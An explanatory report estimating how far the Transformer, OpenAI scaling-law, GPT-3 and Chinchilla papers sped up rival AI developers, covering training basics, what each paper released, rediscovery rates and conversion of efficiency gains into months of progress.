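# How Much the Transformer, Scaling-Law, GPT-3 and Chinchilla Papers Sped Up Rival AI Developers

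## The four papers and what each made public

Between June 2017 and March 2022, three organisations published four papers that today's large language models are built on. Google described the Transformer, the network design these models use. OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, published formulas that predict how much a model improves as it grows, and then described GPT-3, a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. DeepMind, a London laboratory with the same parent company as Google, worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing. Competitors could read all four papers for free. How much time this saved them depends first on what the papers contained, and judging that requires knowing roughly how developers train a language model.

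### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token, or piece of text, that might come next. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

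The model computes its probabilities with a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are the parameters. They start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. During training, the program runs through a batch of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token.

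The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and spreading probability equally over 50,257 tokens gives 10.8. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text. The average never reaches zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

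Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the whole process takes, and a short derivation gives it. To process one token the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find the corrections costs about twice as much, which adds four. Hence

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The formula is a good approximation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations individually for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 1% below the formula's results to 10% above them.

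A budget therefore fixes only the product of parameters and tokens. The same money can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, and two of the four papers are about that choice. Before training starts, developers also have to choose the hyperparameters, which include the number and width of the network's layers, how far each correction moves the parameters (the learning rate), and how much text goes into a batch. Mistakes are expensive because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. The parameters' final values are the model's weights, and anyone who has the file of weights has the model without paying for the training.

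### The papers in order

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which was developed at Google for machine translation. The best translation systems of the time mostly used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token at a time because the computation for each token needs the result for the one before. Extra processors therefore help little, and according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, training time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The Transformer instead connects every position in the text directly with every other through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the text itself, so during training the computations for all positions can run at once. However, the amount of computation attention needs grows with the square of the length. On English-to-German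 translation, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the best earlier system. It trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. A smaller version took twelve hours and still beat every previously published system on that language pair, so any university group with one such machine could use the result.

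In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of how much language models improve with more compute and how best to use it. They trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew, by about 5% with each doubling of the parameters, while the shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) made little difference. They advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and rather little into more text, and stopping training well before the model has finished improving. In October OpenAI followed with *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which reports similar curves for images, video, combinations of images and text, and mathematical problems. Anyone could read the formulas, but they mattered most to developers who were about to pay for a large training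 run and had to choose its size.

Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a language model to do a particular task normally had to train it further on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a large enough model could manage with a few examples, typically 10 to 100, typed in ahead of the question, and no change to its parameters. GPT-3 often could, though it did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 60.5% for the best comparable model with task-specific training and 68.0% for a system that also looked up documents. GPT-3's design was almost the same as that of its predecessor, GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues describe their approach as a fairly straightforward enlargement of it. Few developers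 could repeat the work, because the training used several thousand petaflop/s-days of compute (the formula above gives about 3,600) on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

In DeepMind's paper of March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reconsidered how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They trained over 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had favoured parameters. By that rule DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, was about four times too large for its budget. To test this, they used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and at a quarter of the size it is also much cheaper to run.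 This comparison involves only one pair of large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual short form of the rule, about 20 tokens per parameter, but notes that it is optimal only for the training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter. The rule was useful to anyone who trained language models from scratch, whatever their budget.

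### What each publication released

An openly published paper may explain an idea without providing the code that implements it, or describe a data set without providing the data. The table separates what each paper described from what was released. For the scaling laws, it covers the January 2020 paper.

| | Transformer, Vaswani and colleagues | Scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues | GPT-3, Brown and colleagues | Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues |
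|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Complete design, with equations | Fitted formulas and advice on dividing compute | A much larger model learns tasks from a few examples | Equal-growth rule and three ways to estimate it |
| Hyperparameters | Yes, for both main versions | Yes: optimiser, batch size, steps, schedule | Yes, for eight model sizes | Yes, plus the shapes of 50 smaller models |
| Training code | Yes, in Google's tensor2tensor library | None offered in the methods section | None in the paper's repository | None offered; the paper names the public libraries it used |
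| Training data | Standard public translation sets | Recipe for the web text, no files offered with it | Mixture and filtering method, no training text | Make-up of the collection, no files |
| Weights | None mentioned in the paper | None offered in the methods section | None in the paper's repository | None |
| Public access to the model | None mentioned in the paper | None offered in the methods section | Through OpenAI's paid interface, without the weights | None |

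The repository that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020), has a folder called "data", but a copy of the repository, *gpt 3*, describes the contents as artificial word-scramble and arithmetic problems for testing the model. The rest of the repository consists of sample outputs, statistics on the training text and notes on its overlap with test questions. The paper itself gives a good deal of detail about the training text. About 60% of the mixture came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI cut from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by using a classifier and removing near-duplicates. A competitor could follow that procedure but could not rebuild the two collections of books, because the paper gives their sizes but no titles.

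DeepMind was more explicit about access. The fact sheet at the end of the Chinchilla paper lists "DeepMind researchers" as the model's intended users and rules out a public release. Outsiders also lacked the full measurements behind the rule, so *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which attempts to replicate one of the three estimates, relies on a partial reconstruction of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues call their methods easy to reproduce, which is probably true for a laboratory that can pay for several hundred training runs of its own. Checking the published figures is harder for an outsider without the full measurements.

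The papers after 2017 came with less code and data, but all four included ideas and hyperparameters. Recreating the missing code and data can take a small group months. A large company that already trains language models has its own code and data, so it was more likely to lack the ideas and hyperparameters.

### A method, a number or a proof

A paper can give a competitor a method, a number that guides its spending, or proof that something works. A method lets the competitor build something it could not build before. A guiding number lets it build the same kind of thing in different proportions, with less waste. Proof changes the return it expects from a large investment but adds nothing to its technical means. A demonstration effect occurs when rivals change course because of such proof, whether or not they learn how the thing was done.

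The Transformer paper mainly provided a method, while OpenAI's scaling-law papers and the Chinchilla paper mainly provided numbers. They also offered some proof, since the scaling laws gave reason to expect that larger models would keep improving, and the Chinchilla model showed that the paper's scaling rule held in at least one large case. The GPT-3 paper mainly provided proof that size alone could produce new abilities, because the model's design was nearly the same as that of earlier models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion of GPT-3, records that participants found this effect of size remarkable. The GPT-3 paper's hyperparameters and data recipe helped anyone who wanted to copy the model, but a competitor first had to decide that copying it was worth the money.

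The distinction matters because the Transformer's method, Chinchilla's rule and GPT-3's proof were not equally hard to reach independently. To find the Transformer, somebody had to think of dropping recurrence, but testing the idea then took only twelve hours on one machine. The Chinchilla rule needed little inspiration once somebody doubted the earlier advice, but finding it took hundreds of training runs. GPT-3's proof required one enormous run, with roughly 14,000 times the compute of the larger 2017 translation model, and OpenAI had to commit the money before it knew the result. Competitors who read the paper no longer faced that uncertainty. They would also have learned most of this from a public demonstration of the model without a paper, but they could not have learned a method that way.

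A number used as guidance can be influential even when it is wrong. Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had 178 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher was trained on the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this pattern to the 2020 advice and to GPT-3's example, and they estimate that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens. If they are right, OpenAI's number led its competitors to use part of their compute inefficiently. The token counts alone don't show whether those developers followed the formulas or simply copied GPT-3.

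Later large language models build on all of this work. For the Chinchilla paper, for example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Transformers, took the formula for compute from Kaplan and colleagues, and compared their model with GPT-3. Such use shows that the earlier results were valuable, but not how much later the new model would have come without them. Suppose a competitor had already begun the experiments that lead to the Chinchilla rule and was two months from the answer when DeepMind published. The paper would have saved it two months, though every model it built afterwards would rely on the published rule. If nobody else had been looking, the same use could reflect a gain of years. Citations and borrowed hyperparameters would look alike in both cases, so measuring the speedup requires estimating when competitors would have reached the same capabilities had Google, OpenAI and DeepMind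 kept these results to themselves.

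## How to define the speed-up a paper gives rivals

The speed-up is the date a rival would have reached a capability without the paper, minus the date it did reach it. A rival is any organisation other than the publisher that builds comparable models. Public records usually show when the rival reached the capability, but the date without the paper is always an estimate. Each speed-up applies to one rival and one capability. A paper can save one company six months and another none, and it may save a different amount of time on today's models than on the next ones.

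### Quantities that people mistake for the speed-up

The uptake lag, the time from a paper's publication to a rival's first model that uses it, is easy to measure but doesn't show how much time the paper saved. The lag can be short because the rival had already almost finished the same work, in which case the paper saved it little time. A rival that takes two years to use a paper has still gained three years if it would have needed five on its own.

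Citation counts are a poor measure of time too, as a change in American patent law illustrates. Until 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about 42 months on average. The American Inventors Protection Act then required it to publish most applications after 18 months. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, estimate that publishing a patent one year earlier raised its citations by 12%, but nobody can convert 12% more citations into months. Nor does a citation prove that the citing inventor learned anything. According to Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, before the change the first patent to cite an earlier one was filed on average 30 to 33 months after the earlier one was filed. That is less than 42 months, so some inventors must have filed before the US office had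 published the patent they cite.

The publisher's lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when the rival does. If publishing doesn't change when the publisher reaches later capabilities, the lead shrinks by exactly the speed-up. But publishers also learn from what rivals publish in return. Suppose that without the paper, the publisher would reach a later capability in month 18 and the rival in month 24. With the paper, the rival reaches it in month 18 and also publishes improvements that let the publisher reach it in month 12. The rival has gained six months, but the lead is still six months. The lead can also shrink without any speed-up if the publisher stalls.

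A paper can help a trailing developer catch up without advancing the frontier, which is the most capable model in existence, whoever built it. Suppose a publisher trains with 100 units of compute and a rival with 50, and the publisher finds a method that halves the compute required for any level of performance. If the publisher uses the method before publishing it, its best model is as good as one trained with 200 units using the old method, while the rival's is still at the 50-unit level. After publication, the rival reaches the 100-unit level. It can now build things it couldn't before, but the best model in the world is unchanged. If the rival had 300 units of compute instead, publication would advance the frontier, because the rival's next model would match one trained with 600 units using the old method.

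*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats performance as a function of the money a developer spends on compute. This function rises over time as methods and chips improve. A given level of performance therefore becomes cheaper (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). If all developers get the improvement, small ones reach the large ones' previous performance, but the large ones also improve and stay ahead. Small developers can catch up only on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain on that task.

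### A simple model of when a rival arrives

To build a comparable model, a rival has to learn the result, spend some time turning it into a working system, and have enough compute. It can prepare the system while it waits for the compute. Hence

arrival = the later of (date it learns the result + build time) and (date it has the compute).

Suppose a rival has a build time of nine months and, without the paper, would have learned the result in month 6 after publication. The speed-up depends on when the rival has the compute.

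| Compute available | Arrival with the paper | Arrival without the paper | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
| From month 12 | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| From month 20 | Month 20 | Month 20 | 0 |

A rival that already has the compute gains the full six months, finishing in month 9 instead of month 15. If the compute arrives in month 12, the rival has its system ready in month 9 but waits three months, which halves the gain. If the compute arrives in month 20, the rival gains nothing, because it would have been ready by then even without the paper. The uptake lag is the time the rival takes to finish with the paper's help, so in this example the longest lag goes with the smallest speed-up. Build time doesn't affect the speed-up when the compute is there from the start. A slower rival that needs 24 months with the paper finishes in month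 24 instead of month 30, which is still a gain of six months.

The model assumes that the paper doesn't affect when the compute arrives. This is true for a company waiting for a data centre it has already ordered, but not for one that orders a data centre because of the paper. Suppose a rival buys compute only after it learns the result, and delivery takes 20 months. The compute then arrives in month 20 with the paper and in month 26 without it, so the speed-up is again six months.

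Both situations seem to have occurred after GPT-3. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of Rethink Priorities case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, concludes that access to compute was the main obstacle for developers in general. But DeepMind and Google already had the compute, the engineers and the data. They seem to have lacked the insight that such models are useful and improve predictably with size, which puts them in the first row of the table. For the others, the right row depends on whether GPT-3 itself increased their budgets. It may have for some of them, since Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up development, and sponsorship of compute second.

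Uncertainty about when the rival would have learned the result also affects the expected speed-up. If the rival whose compute arrives in month 12 was equally likely to have learned the result at once or after 12 months, its speed-up is zero in the first case and nine months in the second, or 4.5 months on average. Putting the average delay of six months into the formula gives only three. The speed-up can't fall below zero when the delay is short, but it keeps growing as the delay gets longer, so a small chance of a very long delay can make up much of the expected speed-up.

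The patent law gives a partial check on the model because it changed the date of publication but not the inventions. Hegde and colleagues put the change at about two years, and the published version of their paper, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), put it at about 1.5 years. The average time to the first citing application fell from 30–33 months to 27–29. Other events, such as the collapse of the dot-com boom, could have affected that figure, so Hegde and colleagues also compared each US patent with its European twin, a patent on the same invention whose publication rules had not changed. On this measure the delay fell by 25 to 29%, or roughly eight to ten months if it would otherwise have been 30 to 33 months. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that companies in the biomedical industry licensed inventions about ten months earlier after the change.

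Follow-on work therefore came sooner, but it moved up by less time than publication did. The model predicts this if many inventors were also waiting for something else or would have heard of the invention anyway, but it could equally mean that few inventors read patents. The estimates are also conservative, because the European office had published the twins after 18 months all along. Baruffaldi and Simeth also found that the extra citations came mainly from inventors who already worked in nearby fields. A large AI developer reading a rival's paper is similarly close to the subject, so it probably benefits more from early publication than the average reader of patents does.

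### The routes by which a result reaches rivals

Cottier distinguishes four ways in which an organisation can acquire a product of AI research, such as a trained model, a data set or an idea:

- Open publication: the original authors make it public, or let somebody else do so.
- Replication: another developer trains a model of identical design from scratch and comes within 2% of the original's performance on the same tests.
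- Incremental research: another developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery: two organisations arrive at the same idea independently.

Rethink Priorities left out leaks and espionage because they didn't seem to have mattered by the time of its study. GPT-3-like models are text-predicting models that use all their parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Developers usually arrived at them through incremental research until Meta released OPT-175B, a replica of GPT-3, in May 2022. Rethink Priorities found no significant role for multiple discovery.

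Rivals might have made the discovery themselves if publication had not removed their reason to try. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on the subject, that the people most able to find a result are also likely to hear that somebody has found it, and they then work on something else. Replication and incremental research show how a rival got the result after the paper appeared, but not how long the rival would have taken without it.

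### Independent rediscovery

In the model, a paper can speed up a rival by at most the time the rival would otherwise have taken to learn the result. The rival might have found the result itself, hired somebody who knew it, or read about it in a third laboratory's paper, and the earliest of these sets the limit. A third laboratory that discovers the result limits every rival's speed-up if it publishes, but only its own if it keeps the result secret.

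Scholars have long argued that this cap is low because discoveries are "in the air". The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases in which several people made the same discovery, and Dean Keith Simonton collected 1,434. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used a computer to search for such cases among 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later authors cite the new paper and ignore the old. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery. Breakthroughs often came in such groups, and Li and colleagues conclude that they are inevitable under the right conditions. But two papers can displace the same predecessor decades apart, and the second author may have read the first. Li and colleagues also accept that funding and collaboration affect when a breakthrough happens, so even an inevitable discovery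 can come ten years later without a particular paper.

Estimates of timing need a rate at which different researchers independently make the same discovery. Lists of famous cases don't provide one because nobody counted the discoveries that only one researcher or team made. Clancy assembles several studies that do provide a rate. In Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. About 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, which implies a risk of roughly 2.5% over a whole project. Among US patents the figure is only about 0.02%.

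*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) has the best data. Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and must deposit their results in a shared archive before publication. The archive keeps each deposit hidden until its release, usually two to six months later, so if a second team deposits the same structure before the first deposit is released, the two teams finished independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, which involved 5% of all projects.

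Clancy turns these rates into waiting times. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given result stays at 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody has published it after 20 years. At 10% a year, that chance is 12%. By the same arithmetic, a 50% chance that somebody else finds a result within six months implies a rate of 75% a year. Claiming that rivals were six months away from an AI result therefore means claiming a rate about thirty times that of an ordinary scientific paper.

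Such a claim can still be right, because the rate varies greatly with how important a result looks in advance. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what scientists knew before they started. When ranked by predicted citations, structures near the top were 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom, and teams finished them over two months faster. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that redundancy is high among results whose importance people can predict, and low among those that turn out to be important only afterwards. The measured rates are also too low for this purpose, because they mostly leave out people who dropped a project after hearing that someone else had succeeded.

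Clancy's other evidence comes from periods when politics cut scientists off from each other. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics diverged. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years. Isolated groups evidently don't rediscover everything quickly. But when a laboratory withholds one paper, its rivals can still read the rest of the literature, so the delay is probably shorter than in these cases.

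Evidence about a particular paper is more useful than any general rate. A rival's manuscript that predates the paper shows that the delay was close to zero for that rival. Near-simultaneous papers need to be checked for independence, though. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 papers that looked like simultaneous discoveries and found that 34 were independent, while another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications.

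Earlier papers that went part of the way show that people were working on the problem, but not how long the last step would have taken them. Observing when they finish doesn't settle this, because the paper that takes the last step changes what they do. Hill and Stein found that structural biology teams that lost a race in the middle of their project took 1.4 years longer to complete it than teams that lost after completing theirs. The teams that lost mid-project widened the project and often used the winner's structure to work out their own. The data therefore show what happened to these teams, but not when they would have finished had they won.

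Extrapolating a trend does not require identifying a particular rival. If performance had been improving steadily for years, one can extend the curve to estimate when it would have reached the paper's result. But the earlier points on the curve also come from published work, so extending it means assuming that other laboratories would have kept publishing. That assumption is reasonable if only one paper had been withheld, but much less so if secrecy had become widespread.

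The remaining source is testimony. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, asked companies' top research executives which of their new products they could not have developed without substantial delay if there had been no recent academic research. The average share was about 11% of new products, ranging from 1% in oil to 27% in drugs. Executives know about unpublished projects that outsiders can't see, but they had to estimate what would have happened without the research, and they could have interpreted "substantial delay" differently.

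### Common errors

Universal adoption of a result shows only that developers preferred it to the alternatives they had, though many people treat it as proof that the result was necessary. Alan Turing's account of what machines can compute became the standard one, but Alonzo Church had published an equivalent the year before, and Li and colleagues note that science would have advanced with Church's version as well. Rivals need the capability rather than a particular method, so a different method that provides it limits the speed-up just as rediscovery does.

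Adding up the speed-ups from several papers usually gives the wrong total. Suppose a rival needs two results and would have found each in six months, working on both at once. Withholding either paper or both delays the rival by six months, but the sum is twelve. Now suppose either result would be enough. Withholding one paper causes no delay, so the sum is zero, but withholding both delays the rival by six months. The sum is right when, for example, the rival can't start looking for the second result until it has the first. Cottier avoids the problem for OpenAI's 2020 papers by making a single estimate, six months, of the delay if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws.

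A paper can also slow its readers down. Suppose a rival would have reached a given capability in month 15 without the paper, but the paper leads it to train a wastefully large model, and it doesn't have enough compute for that until month 16. The speed-up is then minus one month. Developers widely adopted OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size, but it may have slowed some of them in this way. Counting only the papers that helped makes publication look more useful to rivals than it was.

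Finally, the people who know most about a result often have an interest in how close others were to finding it. A laboratory criticized for helping its competitors benefits if people think they were about to find the result anyway. Researchers who want credit would rather have people believe that others were years behind, and the rivals may prefer to say that they already had the idea. Even people with no such interest can be badly wrong. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed estimated a 27% risk that a competitor would beat them between submission and publication, but the rate in the archive's records was 3%. A statement that a rival was close therefore deserves much more weight if an experiment log, draft or compute order from before the publication date supports it.

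## How to convert an efficiency gain into months

Testimony about how close rivals were to a result is unreliable, so an estimate that doesn't depend on it is useful. One approach is to convert the compute a result saves into time. If a new method reaches the same performance with a seventh of the compute, a rival without the method can still make up the factor of seven by waiting for other improvements or getting more chips. The number of months this takes is an estimate of how much time the method would save the rival.

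The approach suits the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens, because both make training more efficient. The GPT-3 paper mainly gave rivals a reason to spend money, so the approach doesn't suit it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f of compute, such that a model trained with the old method on compute C performs as well, on a measure such as loss, as one trained with the new method on compute C / f(C). If the old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach some loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, then f(10²¹) = 5.

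The efficiency gain can be fivefold at one compute budget and fiftyfold at another, so a single figure holds only for a particular budget or as an average over many. If the old method stops improving at some level of loss, no amount of compute lets it match a model with lower loss, so the gain over the old method can't be expressed as a number at that point.

The most direct way to measure the gain is to train models with both methods and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. Using figures from published papers avoids the new training runs, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Transformer. The smaller of Google's two 2017 translation models took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train and did at least as well as an earlier system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a factor of 23. The larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and did about as well as a system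 that took 1.2 × 10²¹, a factor of 52. Sanderson and colleagues therefore put the gain at 20 to 50 times. However, the earlier system in the second comparison was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. Ensembles use a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy, so part of the factor of 52 comes from comparing a single model with an ensemble.

The result also depends on the level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88% accuracy.

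### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the formula in the Chinchilla paper,

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. They then assumed that parameters and tokens become more effective every year at a constant rate, so that a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Fitting the formula to the 231 results gives both rates, and because compute is about 6ND, efficiency in the use of compute grows at the sum of the two. It doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

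In the fit behind this figure, improvements in the use of text by themselves doubled efficiency about every nine months, while improvements in the use of parameters took about twelve years to do the same. Almost all the measured progress therefore came from getting more out of each token. Neither rate is statistically significant alone, though their sum is, and Ho and colleagues note that their method can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text.

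To isolate the Transformer, they compared the 103 Transformers in their data with the 127 other models. At the same size and with the same amount of text, the Transformers' reducible loss was 4.6% lower. Loss falls so slowly with compute that the other models would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up this small difference, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That estimate is for a budget of 10²⁵ operations. At 10²² it is 6.6, which is close because the method assumes that the Transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every size.

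They estimated the gain from Chinchilla's rule without the 231 models, by comparing the loss formulas from the OpenAI and DeepMind papers. By this comparison, the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models like PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. They summarize this as a two- to fourfold saving for the largest models.

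### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models, starting with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and undoing one design choice at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network encodes the position of each token. Each choice improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, less than the factor of 21.7 they would have expected from multiplying the separate gains. Both numbers are far smaller than the factor of 22,000 by which efficiency grew between 2014 and 2023 on Ho and colleagues' trend.

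Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale dependence, meaning that some gains grow with compute. To test this, they trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The loss above the unavoidable minimum fell as a power of compute, C^(−α), where α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer therefore raised the exponent by 0.022, while later improvements to the Transformer raised it by only 0.004.

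The exponents determine how quickly the gain grows. To match a 2017-style Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets, so it grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 77 at 2017 compute budgets. They assume that the budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, making them about 4,750 times larger by 2023. This raises the gain about 16-fold, to roughly 1,200.

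Their own calculation for 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of 1,309 times, in two steps. Switching from an LSTM to a Transformer sized according to OpenAI's 2020 advice gives a gain of 352 times, and resizing it by Chinchilla's rule multiplies that by another 3.7. The inefficiency of the 2020 advice has therefore already lowered the figure of 352.

These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 10¹⁷ operations. The budget for 2023 is 1.3 × 10²² operations, or 130,000 times as many, so small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. Their estimate of the total gain from all innovations,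 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper had put the total at 6,930.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the people behind the 8.4-month estimate, criticized the earlier version for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. It added that scale dependence could change with scale, so a slope measured on tiny models might not hold for large ones. The data on published models can't show whether it does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated efficiency gains from models' test scores, but had too few suitable starting models at different budgets to analyse scale dependence.

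The figure of 77 is safer because the 2017 budget is only about 27 times that of the largest LSTM run. But it still compares the Transformer with an LSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They accept that better tuning might narrow the gap. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, developers would have spent the following years on that tuning or on other designs. Ho and colleagues' comparison group includes several such alternatives, so 7.2 is a better guide to what rivals would have lost, at least if the gain doesn't grow much with compute.

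Because of scale dependence, the same papers also helped rivals with large budgets far more than small laboratories. At 10¹⁶ operations, which a small laboratory can easily afford, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations together increased efficiency only about 20-fold. The pattern probably holds for the Transformer too, since Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts many past improvements in training among those that help more at larger budgets.

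### What Chinchilla's rule saves

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was correct and used it to calculate the loss of a Transformer sized by the 2020 advice. They then calculated the least compute that would reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. At 2017 budgets, the two splits give almost the same loss, so using the best one saves almost no compute. The factor reaches 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations and continues to rise with larger budgets.

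Cottier made a similar calculation for GPT-3, using the size that OpenAI chose. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.0025. The model that reaches that loss with the least training compute has about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, and takes 1.05 × 10²³ operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, so the rule cuts the compute for an equivalent model, and hence the cost of training it, to about a third. The smaller model also costs much less to run, but the compute-equivalent gain doesn't include that saving.

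At GPT-3's budget, Gundlach and colleagues' formula would put the saving at a factor of about 11 rather than 3, because their version of the 2020 advice calls for roughly 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens. OpenAI had less to gain because it trained a smaller model on more text. The saving therefore depends on how developers actually chose their models' sizes, and Cottier's figure is the better estimate for those who copied GPT-3's proportions.

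Both calculations use constants from the third of DeepMind's three estimates, so any error in it would affect both. *Chinchilla Scaling* found that this estimate fits the reconstructed data poorly and disagrees with the other two. Justifying its narrow error margins would have taken over 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably did fewer than 500.

### From a factor to months

A gain of 2 is worth one doubling of efficiency, a gain of 4 is worth two, and so on. The conversion is therefore

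months = log₂(gain) × doubling time.

For the Transformer, log₂(7.2) is 2.85, and multiplying by 8.4 months gives about 24 months. Ho and colleagues get a similar figure a different way, by calculating that the Transformer accounts for about 20% of all efficiency gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress. For Chinchilla's rule, log₂(3.7) is 1.89, which gives about 16 months.

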